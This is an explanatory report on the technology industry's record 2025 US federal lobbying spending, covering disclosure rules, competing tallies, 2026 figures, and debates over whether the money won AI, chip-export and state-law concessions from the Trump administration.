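# Big Tech's record $109 million in US lobbying in 2025, and what it won

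## What was reported in January 2026, and how lobbying is disclosed

Federal lobbying is paid work to influence Congress or the executive branch of the US government. It is legal, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and file public reports on their subjects and spending. Reports for the last three months of a year are due around January 20, so journalists add up the year's spending in late January. On January 22, 2026, Emily Birnbaum and Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the biggest US technology companies had spent a record $109 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

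Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) opens by describing a strategy for succeeding in Donald Trump's Washington: spend at record levels, visit the White House, and flatter the president often. Business leaders around the world follow it, according to the article, but few industries adopted it as quickly as the largest technology companies, which want more from the government now that AI is becoming an engine of US growth. The article names the chip designer Nvidia, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) among the companies that expanded their government relations offices.

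That describes what the companies did and strongly hints that it worked. The claim that they won "key concessions" on AI rules, chip exports and trade comes from bullet-point summaries on republished copies of the article. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated Bloomberg's figures and added that the government had "rewarded" big spenders with support for data centers and looser limits on chip sales to China. It offers no evidence that the spending caused these gains, and later says only that policy "mirrored the interests" of the companies that spent most. The advocacy group Issue One, which tallied a smaller set of companies, wrote that their spending "paid off".

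The White House gives a different account. When the news outlet NOTUS asked how talks with lobbyists had shaped White House thinking on data centers, spokesperson Liz Huston said Trump decides "based solely on what's best for the country" (Spotlight PA, 2026).

In this report, a "concession" means a government decision that a company asked for and benefits from, whatever the reason for the decision. A company can therefore receive concessions from a president who would have made the same choices without hearing from it.

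### Who decides what

Congress can pass a statute that overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption, and this is the surest way to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct an agency to use powers it already has, but it cannot by itself repeal a state law. Issue One therefore overstates what Trump's December 2025 order could do when it says the order "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation". *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes the order more accurately with the phrase "aims to limit".

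The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and applies export controls. A company needs a BIS license to sell a controlled product, such as an advanced AI chip, to a buyer in China. The president can set the policy that BIS follows, so news reports tend to say that Trump banned or allowed a chip. Congress can also intervene. The GAIN AI Act, for example, would have made US chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists the bill among the year's lobbying subjects.

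These differences determine whom a lobbyist goes to see. A lobbyist trying to kill a bill goes to the House and Senate, while one seeking a license goes to the Commerce Department or, above it, the White House. In 2025 the White House mattered more than usual because, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), it largely dictated AI policy.

### How the Lobbying Disclosure Act works

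The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect the filings. Their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains the rules but does not have the force of law. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the act. Congress amended it in 2007 to require more disclosure, more often, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*.

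Registration depends first on whether an individual counts as a lobbyist. Someone is a lobbyist for a client if they both make more than one "lobbying contact" and, over any three months, spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on "lobbying activities". The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent and contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

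There is also a money test. A company with in-house lobbyists is exempt if its lobbying costs no more than $16,000 in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less. Anyone who meets both tests must register within 45 days. All the companies in Bloomberg's story spend far more than these amounts.

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a "covered official" on a client's behalf, on one of the subjects the act names. In Congress, members and their staff are covered. In the executive branch, the covered officials are the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, holders of the five top grades of federal post, generals and admirals, and a class of political appointees known as Schedule C. Most career civil servants, even quite senior ones, are not covered. A call to the Secretary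 of Commerce about chip policy is therefore a lobbying contact, but the same call to a career licensing officer at BIS is not. The act also exempts requests for a meeting or a status update, if the caller does not try to influence anyone, and information that a company must supply under an existing contract, permit or license.

The dollar figures measure "lobbying activities", a wider term that covers the contacts plus the planning, research and background work behind them. The guidance gives the example of a defense contractor whose chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a covered official. The executive spends too little time on lobbying activities to count as a lobbyist, but the company must still report the cost of the plane ticket, a proportionate share of the executive's salary, and the cost of the research assistant who wrote the talking points. It does not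 have to name the executive. A lobbying total can therefore include the cost of a chief executive's visit to the White House without the visit appearing anywhere else in the filings.

Each registrant then files a quarterly report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the quarter's end. It contains:

- one dollar figure for the quarter
- a code for each general issue area, such as trade or defense
- the specific issues under each code, with bill numbers where there are bills
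- the houses of Congress and the federal agencies contacted on each
- the lobbyists who worked on each, with any government posts they held in the previous 20 years
- any foreign entity's interest in the issues

The dollar figure is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The act sets no special record-keeping rules. A company may have its staff track the share of their time spent lobbying and apply the average to its budget, or it may report its Washington office's whole budget plus outside costs. Two companies that did identical work could therefore follow the rules and report rather different sums.

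Companies could also be using different definitions of lobbying. Under Method A on the disclosure form, a company follows the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which excludes state lobbying and advertising that urges citizens to contact their representatives. Under Method C, it follows the tax code, which includes both, and the company may not subtract them. The tax code also covers fewer executive branch officials, so some contacts with the administration are not counted. Nvidia (2026) marked Method C on its report for the first quarter of 2026. A Method C total can include spending on state lobbying, even though news stories count it all as federal.

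Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client and list their income from that client, while a company reports its expenses. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the fourth quarter of 2025, and The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 from Nvidia for the third quarter. A company has to include these fees in its own total, along with the part of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying, so adding the firms' income to the company's expenses counts the fees twice.

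### One of Nvidia's reports

Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for January to March 2025 is a fair specimen. The amount was $940,000, according to the data site Quiver Quantitative. The rest of the report comes to this:

| Issue area | Subjects listed | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Semiconductor trade policy, AI, export controls | House, Senate, Commerce, Treasury, National Security Council, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
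| Energy | AI and energy, including computing and research | House, Senate, Energy |
| Labor and antitrust | AI, competition policy, workforce, research | House, Senate, Commerce, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Computer industry | Chip design and manufacture, AI | House, Senate, Commerce, National Security Council, National Economic Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
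| Defense | Chip design and manufacture, AI | House, Senate |

The two councils and the science office are part of the White House. The report lists the same two lobbyists, Ned Finkle and Stewart Barber, on every page. Barber previously worked for a senator, for the US Trade Representative and in Trump's first White House.

The form doesn't break spending down by row, so it doesn't show how much of the $940,000 Nvidia spent on export controls that quarter. It also doesn't show how the money was split between Congress and the administration, since every row lists both houses and four of the five also list departments or White House offices. A year later, Nvidia again gave a single figure, $1.29 million, for five issue areas, though by then it named five lobbyists and listed several bills on chip exports.

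The form also has no line for what the company wanted. Under trade, Nvidia listed the "implementation" of the Export Control Reform Act and amendments to the export regulations, along with an interim BIS rule that it identified only by number. A company seeking tighter controls could have written the same words, so other sources are needed to show that Nvidia wanted looser ones. This matters for judging concessions, because the first step is to establish that the company asked for them. The form also leaves out when contacts took place, how many there were, and which officials took part.

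The descriptions can be close to boilerplate. The Clerk and the Secretary want each report to tell the public, on its own, what the specific issue was. In its report on its work for Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, the Vogel Group described its subject as chip design, manufacturing and AI, with no specific legislation pending "in 2025 Q1". This wording, including the wrong quarter, matches the line Nvidia had used in its own report in April.

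### "Lobbying the Trump administration on AI"

The filings do not show that the companies spent all $109 million lobbying the Trump administration, or that all of it went to lobbying on AI, although people often summarize Bloomberg's finding that way.

Axios found in the filings that AI and chip companies lobbied the White House and the Commerce, Defense and Justice Departments, among others, in the third quarter of 2025. But the same filings also cover lobbying of Congress, and the totals do not separate the two.

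The subject of the lobbying is even harder to identify for the largest spenders. Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft lobbied on AI in that quarter and, according to Axios, also on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy, online safety, European technology rules, copyright and Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post). OpenAI sells only AI, but its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses little more. Under the computer industry code, it has a single line that reads "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

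Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' 2025 earnings from AI-related work alone at almost $130 million. This is a different measure from the $109 million, but AI work is hard to isolate here too, because an outside firm reports one fee per client and does not divide it by subject either.

Even a form with a dollar line for every issue might not show clearly how much was spent on each one. Joseph Hoefer, the chief AI officer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that in Congress "AI became the bucket where everything gets dumped", citing workforce policy, national security, children's online safety and data governance. A lobbyist could report a meeting about a chatbot and teenagers as AI or online safety, and a meeting about power lines for a data center as AI or energy. For now, the $109 million total combines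 money Meta spent talking to senators about privacy with money Nvidia spent talking to the Commerce Department about chips for China.

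## How the $109 million was counted, and what has been spent since

The disclosure law specifies what each company reports, but "Big Tech" has no agreed definition, so anyone who adds up the reports has to choose which companies to include. Bloomberg Government's list extends well beyond the familiar giants but omits one of them.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* names eleven companies in its account of the total: Meta, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The consumer technology site 9to5Mac noticed on the day of the story that Apple was missing and checked the Senate's records. Its article, *Apple spent $10 million on U.S. lobbying in 2025*, says Apple reported exactly $10 million, its highest annual total. That would have put Apple fourth, just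 ahead of Microsoft, and raised the total to about $119 million.

The eleven companies probably don't account for the whole $109 million either. The six with known yearly totals spent about $74.5 million. Oracle ranked below Microsoft, so it spent at most $9.4 million. Scaling up partial-year figures gives roughly $6 million for Qualcomm, $4 million for AMD, at most about $4 million for Intel, and $3 million for Andreessen Horowitz. About $7 million is still unaccounted for, so the tally probably includes at least one more company.

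The table shows 2024 and 2025 lobbying spending for every large company with a known total for both years. The 2024 figures for Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Snap come from Axios, and the rest come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, 9to5Mac and Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*.

| Company | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | Change | Named in accounts of the $109 million? |
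|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.2 | 26.29 | Up about 8% | Yes |
| Amazon | 17.6 | 17.7 to 17.9 | Roughly level | Yes |
| Google (its own report) | 12.1 | 13.10 | Up 8% | Yes |
| Apple | 7.8 | 10.00 | Up 28% | No |
| Microsoft | 9.5 | 9.36 | Down 1% | Yes |
| ByteDance (TikTok's parent) | 10.4 | 8.3 | Down 20% | No |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.9 | More than 7 times as much | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | Up 70% | Yes |
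| Snap | 0.95 | 1.02 | Up 7% | No |
| X | 0.72 | 0.72 | None | No |

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, hired its first federal lobbyists in March 2024. It reported spending a total of about $3.1 million on lobbying in its four quarterly reports for 2025.

Several companies spent less on lobbying in 2025, although headlines described a surge. ByteDance made the largest cut in the table, in the same year that Trump postponed the deadline for it to sell TikTok and then brokered a sale. Qualcomm and Intel cut their budgets substantially, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Oracle trimmed its own. The same article reports that Amazon spent slightly less than in 2024, but its 2025 figure of $17.89 million is slightly above the $17.6 million that Axios found for 2024, a difference too small to matter.

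### Rival tallies

Issue One counted $71 million in lobbying spending in 2025 by eight companies: Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. The list leans toward social media, one of the subjects the group campaigns on. It leaves out Amazon, Apple and Oracle, and Nvidia is its only chip company. Adding Amazon and Apple would bring the total to about $99 million.

At the other end, Claypool's *Robo-Trump*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, puts the total at $314 million for just the first three quarters of 2025. That covers two whole industries as defined by the research group OpenSecrets: $226 million from electronics businesses, including Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI, and $88 million from internet businesses, including Meta, Amazon and Google. The 20 largest spenders account for 40 percent of the money, and even they include Samsung, the South Korean conglomerate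 SK Group, China's Tencent, eBay and two trade associations. The other 60 percent came from organizations that each spent less than $3.13 million in the nine months. Claypool nonetheless counts the full $314 million as "Big Tech" influence spending. The figure is a fair measure of the technology sector's spending, but it includes too many other organizations to be a good measure of spending by the handful of companies most readers will have in mind.

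A company's total can also depend on which of its subsidiaries are counted. Reports put Alphabet's 2025 spending at either $13.1 million or $16.62 million, and both figures come from filings. The smaller is the yearly total for Google Client Services LLC, the subsidiary that files for Google's Washington office. Quiver Quantitative published its reports of $3.17 million for the second quarter and $3.35 million for the fourth, and the other two quarters were about $3.0 million and $3.6 million. The larger figure, from Issue One, covers the whole Alphabet group. Fortune (2026), reporting Issue One's data, notes that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, such as Google and YouTube.

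Issue One probably didn't reach its higher Google figure by adding the fees of outside lobbying firms to Google's own report. Nvidia hired several outside firms that year, so its total would also have jumped if Issue One had added those fees for every company. Instead, Issue One's figure for Nvidia is almost identical to the one in the $109 million tally, and its figure for Meta is identical. Microsoft shows a smaller gap of the same kind as Google's, $10.1 million against $9.36 million, and subsidiaries are the likely reason there too.

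Both Alphabet figures probably understate what the company spends on lobbying. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that Google keeps a significant part of its lobbying costs out of public view by using a lobbying subsidiary, whose reports omit the value of senior executives' lobbying. Other companies have similar subsidiaries, but lobbying lawyers told the watchdog group that these generally exist to make expenses easier to calculate. Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) traces the change to the end of 2018, when Google had been the top corporate spender for two years running and its leaders were tired of reading about it. Meta's lead over Google, $26.29 million to $13.1 million, may therefore be partly due to how Google reports its costs.

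OpenAI's $2.99 million total covers only its for-profit company. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI filed a separate report for another $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025).

### Counting the same money twice

A company's own total includes the fees it pays to outside firms, and those firms report the same fees. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* says precise totals for all lobbying are hard to produce because of this double reporting.

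In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia reported spending $1.4 million on lobbying, which already included the $120,000 that BGR Government Affairs listed as income from Nvidia. Someone who searches the database for "Nvidia" and adds up every result will count that $120,000 twice and get $1.52 million, plus the fees of any other firms Nvidia hired.

For the same reason, adding the $109 million to the almost $130 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025 would count some fees twice. When Meta pays a firm to work on an AI bill, the fee is part of both sums. The $130 million is also imprecise. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes the method used for the first three quarters, when the total was almost $92 million. It counts a lobbying firm's entire fee from any report that contains one of a list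 of keywords, including "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses". If a client paid for a year's work on taxes and one meeting on robotics, the whole fee would count.

Trade associations can create another overlap, because members report dues that also fund the lobbying the associations report. Claypool's tally and Issue One's 2026 tallies include both members and associations, so they count some of that money twice. The effect on Issue One's totals is small, since the two associations it names, TechNet and NetChoice, spent only $500,000 combined in the second quarter of 2026.

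### Was it a record?

Adding companies to the list each year raises the total, so a fair comparison uses the same companies in both years. The ten companies in the table spent about $85.7 million in 2024 and about $94.5 million in 2025, a rise of 10 percent. Nvidia accounted for almost half of the increase. The other nine together spent about 5 percent more.

Earlier years also support the claim, though the increase was smaller than some reports suggest. Axios put technology lobbying at $68 million in 2023 and $85.6 million in 2024, which would be a 26 percent rise. The 2024 total matches the sum for the nine companies Axios listed, but those companies' 2023 figures add up to about $78.5 million, so their spending rose about 9 percent in 2024. The same nine spent at least $90 million in 2025.

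Issue One's totals have the same problem. Its $71 million for 2025 covers eight companies, but the $61.5 million for 2024 in Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* leaves out two of them, Nvidia and OpenAI. Comparing those totals suggests growth of 15 percent. Working back from the growth rates Issue One published for each company gives about $64 million for all eight in 2024, which makes the growth about 11 percent.

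Big Tech's 2025 lobbying total was a record going back at least to 2023, and probably further, since Fortune reports that the companies' lobbying has nearly doubled since 2020. The Washington Examiner reported that federal lobbying as a whole also reached a record, at $3.77 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, 12 percent above the previous high. Sludge (2025), a news site that covers money in politics, cited a Washington Post tally that put the rise over 2024 at 21 percent. On either measure, the big technology companies as a group did not increase their lobbying faster than other lobbies did. Something was driving up spending across industries, so the technology companies' rise does not by itself need a special explanation, although Nvidia's does.

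### Beside other industries and the companies' own revenue

Bloomberg Government puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.3 billion, so the $109 million is about 2 percent of it. The drug industry is by far the largest spender. According to The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space*, drug and health product companies spent $105.4 million in the second quarter of 2025 alone, nearly as much as the technology companies in the $109 million tally spent all year. The drug industry outspent the electronics industry, which came second that quarter, by 38 percent.

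But that compares an entire industry with about a dozen companies. The gap between whole sectors is much smaller. Claypool's figures for three quarters are $341 million for pharmaceuticals and $314 million for electronics and internet businesses combined.

Meta spent more on lobbying than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But PhRMA, the drugmakers' trade group, spent nearly $29.7 million in the first three quarters, Sludge reported, which is more than Meta spent all year. Drug companies pool much of their lobbying in a trade group, while Meta does most of its own, so technology looks more dominant in rankings of companies than in rankings of industries.

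Defense contractors are a closer match because they too are a few large companies that depend heavily on federal decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that the eight largest spent $19.68 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Seven large technology companies (Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Tesla) spent $21.25 million. Lockheed Martin, the top contractor, spent $4.18 million, slightly less than Amazon.

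All these sums are tiny compared with the companies' income. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Its revenue that quarter was $64.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), so it spent about nine cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue. Meta could afford to spend ten times as much, so money probably isn't what limits its lobbying. A rise of two million dollars in a year is therefore weak evidence of how much more Meta wanted from the government.

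### The figures for 2026

Spending kept rising in the first half of 2026, but the growth came from different companies. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million from January to June for 11 companies and their leading trade associations, 10 percent more than the same organizations spent a year earlier. (The article's subtitle wrongly gives the period as April to June.) The daily average in the title is lower than Issue One's 2025 figure of "nearly $330,000 per day" because the 2025 figure divides by the days when Congress was in session, while the 2026 figure divides by every calendar day.

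The next table shows quarterly lobbying spending by Meta and three AI companies, in millions of dollars. The second-quarter 2025 figures for Meta and Nvidia are Claypool's nine-month totals minus the other two quarters.

| Quarter | Meta | Nvidia | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Q2 2025 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
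| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 1.29 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.99 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.97 |

Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $4.3 million more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The total for all the companies and associations on Issue One's list rose by only $3.7 million, so the others combined spent slightly less than before. Alphabet spent more, but Meta, still the largest spender, spent about $900,000 less.

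Anthropic's lobbying spending has risen most steeply. In the first quarter of 2026 the company passed Nvidia and moved back ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both set spending records that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter Anthropic came close to Oracle's $2 million, and by midyear it had spent more than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Next Web linked Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending to their planned stock market listings and the November midterm elections.

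Nvidia's spending is harder to reconcile with the idea that more lobbying money brings more results. It peaked in the third quarter of 2025 and then fell for three straight quarters. The first drop came in the quarter when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to China.

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent roughly as much on lobbying as it had a year earlier, while spending by the three AI companies jumped again. Sources differ on their combined total. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts it at almost $6 million, based on the official filings, and reports a record for each company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, puts it at about $7.5 million.

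POGO's figures for earlier quarters are also higher than the three companies' own reports. It reports a rise of 23 percent from the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, while the companies reported $4.42 million. It also reports a rise of 61 percent from the third quarter of 2025, which implies about $4.7 million, while the companies reported $3.8 million. It puts their spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, while their reports total about $28 million, not counting Anthropic's spending in 2024.

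The most likely explanation is that POGO counted some spending twice, by adding the income that outside firms reported from the three companies to totals that already included it. The gap in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1.7 million, which is plausible because it equals 17 contracts at $100,000 each, and BGR alone had charged Nvidia $120,000 for a single quarter. Separate filings by affiliates, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, could explain a little of the difference, but the one known example was for $150,000. POGO's finding that spending rose steeply still holds, since the companies' own reports show an increase of roughly a third in one quarter. The figure of almost $6 million is safer for the amount spent.

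## Three explanations of why policy went the companies' way

As technology companies' lobbying grew in 2025, federal policy moved in directions that several of them had asked for. Critics of the industry conclude that money and favors bought the decisions. Officials answer that the Trump administration would have chosen these policies anyway, to speed growth and to beat China. Some people who work in or near the White House think lobbying budgets matter little compared with a chief executive's phone calls to the president. If they are right, budgets may have grown because government decisions now matter more to the companies.

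More than one of these accounts can be true, and the right one for chip exports may be wrong for state AI laws.

### Money and favors

Alix Fraser, vice president of advocacy at Issue One, accuses technology companies of "pay-to-play politics at a scale rarely seen". The group says the companies spent heavily to influence an administration full of people from their own industry, and the White House then made policy for them while Congress stood by. TikTok is one of its examples. Trump postponed ByteDance's deadline for selling the app despite a law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld, and the eventual buyers included Oracle and Andreessen Horowitz, whose lobbying is counted in the $109 million. Michael Beckel, Issue One's research director, told the news site Raw Story that industry leaders who make themselves heard through contributions and lobbying "have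 a prime seat at the table right now".

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* looks beyond lobbying and counts at least $653 million in election spending and gifts to Trump and Republicans, more than half of it from Elon Musk. The favors it says were won in return include the push to override state AI laws, faster data center construction, less enforcement of the law against technology companies, federal contracts, and trade pressure on countries that regulate American firms.

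Public Citizen relies mostly on executives' own words and the order of events. Before the inauguration, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said of Trump's wish to cut regulation, "if I can help him do that, I'm going to help him". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thanked Trump for the administration's part in reducing the penalties sought in an antitrust case against the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head fundraising dinner for a pro-Trump super PAC, and looser limits on Nvidia's chips followed. Another advocacy group, Tech Oversight, says the administration has dropped or settled major investigations into all the companies Public Citizen discusses.

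Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues more generally that election spending affects who can run, who wins and what the winners support, and that lobbying continues to influence them once they are in office. The center argues that AI companies are copying the cryptocurrency industry, and the oil and drug industries before it. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the 2026 midterms to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. That money was meant to shape the next Congress, so it is poor evidence about why the White House acted as it did in 2025.

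Some of Trump's supporters are just as suspicious. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that some conservatives and Republican governors saw the White House's approach as a giveaway to AI companies at the states' expense. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now a podcast host, told Axios that David Sacks "completely misleads the President" on preemption. Sacks is a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026. According to Issue One, he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies after he sold some of his best-known holdings.

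Bannon blames the people around Trump but does not make the usual pay-to-play charge that someone paid the president. Issue One comes close to the same view in its statement on the December 2025 order against state AI laws, saying Big Tech "successfully leveraged those around the president" after spending millions on lobbying and ballroom donations.

Asked in January 2025 about the technology billionaires at his inauguration, Trump said, "They're not going to get anything from me." That denial is weak evidence because it comes from the person accused, but the critics still have to show that the companies would not have got the same decisions anyway.

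### Policies the administration already wanted

The best evidence that the administration was acting on its own views is that Trump promised to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI safety before the spending rose. Biden signed the order in October 2023. At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump said he would cancel it "on Day One", The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Republican Party repeated the pledge in its July 2024 platform, according to Fortune (2024). Nvidia's lobbying budget was still small that year. Trump rescinded the order on the day he took office and signed a replacement three days later, Fortune (2025) reported.

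The replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), is less than two pages long and makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to identify every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of that policy. He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025, almost exactly on schedule. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes much of what critics later called favors to the companies. It promotes American data centers and chip factories, and it calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations to see whether any "unduly burden AI innovation". An administration that announces such a review may drop a case because it dislikes the case, even if the company under investigation never donated.

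The industry may have influenced Trump's pledges even though he made them before the spending rose. The largest companies were already lobbying heavily by 2024, and Fortune noted during the campaign that the views of JD Vance, Trump's running mate, were partly shaped by Silicon Valley figures who wanted less AI regulation. The pledges also covered only Biden's order and censorship. Trump did not promise in them to override state AI laws or to sell advanced chips to China. Public Citizen doesn't include the repeal of Biden's order in its list of favors, so critics hardly dispute the decision that best fits the administration's account.

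The record on state laws is mixed. The White House's Action Plan proposed to keep some federal money from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but said Washington should not "interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". The December order went further and set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. Trump argued that companies could not build in America if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

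Officials had a worked-out argument for allowing chip exports. In July 2025, when the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its weaker H20 chip to China, Sacks said the aim was to take customers from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. The reasoning was that if Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, it could use the revenue to grow and then compete with American companies everywhere else. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) quotes him saying the United States was not selling China "the latest and greatest chips". Lowe's *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" the same day.

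Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser from venture capital, wanted most of the world to run on American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Before the Action Plan, Trump had scrapped Biden's worldwide framework for controlling chip exports and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. The think tank CNAS (2025) thought both moves foreshadowed the plan's emphasis on selling American AI abroad.

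But the plan offers American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which do not include China. It recommends denying adversaries advanced computing power, which it calls a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", and proposes new ways to check where chips end up. The plan was published eight days after Sacks defended the H20 sales, which the administration itself had stopped only three months before. So the claim that officials wanted these policies all along is strong for Biden's order, fair for state laws, and weak for chips to China.

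Huang had been making the argument about Huawei for months before Sacks did. Muhammad Zuhair of the hardware site Wccftech concluded that the administration had "adopted his narrative" (Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s H20 AI Chip Ban Was Reportedly Lifted*). If so, Sacks could be sincere and the decision could still be a lobbying success, because lobbyists try to change officials' minds.

### A direct line to the president

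Huang did much of that persuading himself. Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* quotes an anonymous White House official who says a request would normally "move up the ladder" to the president. The official asks why an executive who can now call Trump directly would "go through lobbyists and take months and months". Lobbyists and departments may still settle the details. A Republican operative told Transformer that Huang was "in the building constantly" and had managed the relationship better than anyone.

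Trump has described such a relationship with Tim Cook. When Cook announced he was stepping down as Apple's chief executive, Trump wrote that Cook used to call him, though never too often, "and I would help him where I could". MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Friends and Influence POTUS* explains why this works better than it used to. Power has moved from Congress to the White House, so a company now has one person to persuade instead of hundreds.

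The clearest case came in May 2026. Officials had spent weeks negotiating an order under which AI companies could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support. On May 21, Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, when executives were already on their way to it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had each called the president to object. Sacks, who no longer held his White House post, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

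Lobbying budgets don't predict that result well. Anthropic and OpenAI lost even though both had just reported their highest quarterly spending. Meta has the largest budget, but Musk's company X has a small one, and Sacks was calling as a private citizen. Money may still have mattered, because Musk had given hundreds of millions of dollars to elect Trump and other Republicans, and a donor that large can probably get his calls answered. Trump may also have acted out of conviction, since he said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

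Nvidia also makes up so much of the stock market that Huang can warn, "If my thing goes down, the whole market goes down," an industry source told Transformer. A president who cares about share prices has a reason to listen to him, however much Nvidia spends on lobbying.

### Spending that follows policy

If companies win favorable policy through phone calls, the rise in their lobbying budgets still needs explaining. One explanation is that pending decisions cause the spending, rather than the other way around. A company may hire lobbyists because a pending decision threatens a large part of its sales, and some months later the government sometimes decides in its favor. Spending would then rise before the favorable decision even if the lobbyists had changed nobody's mind.

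Nvidia had so much at stake that even a slight chance of success would justify what it spent on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that export limits cost the company $50 billion in sales to China, about ten thousand times its lobbying bill for 2025.

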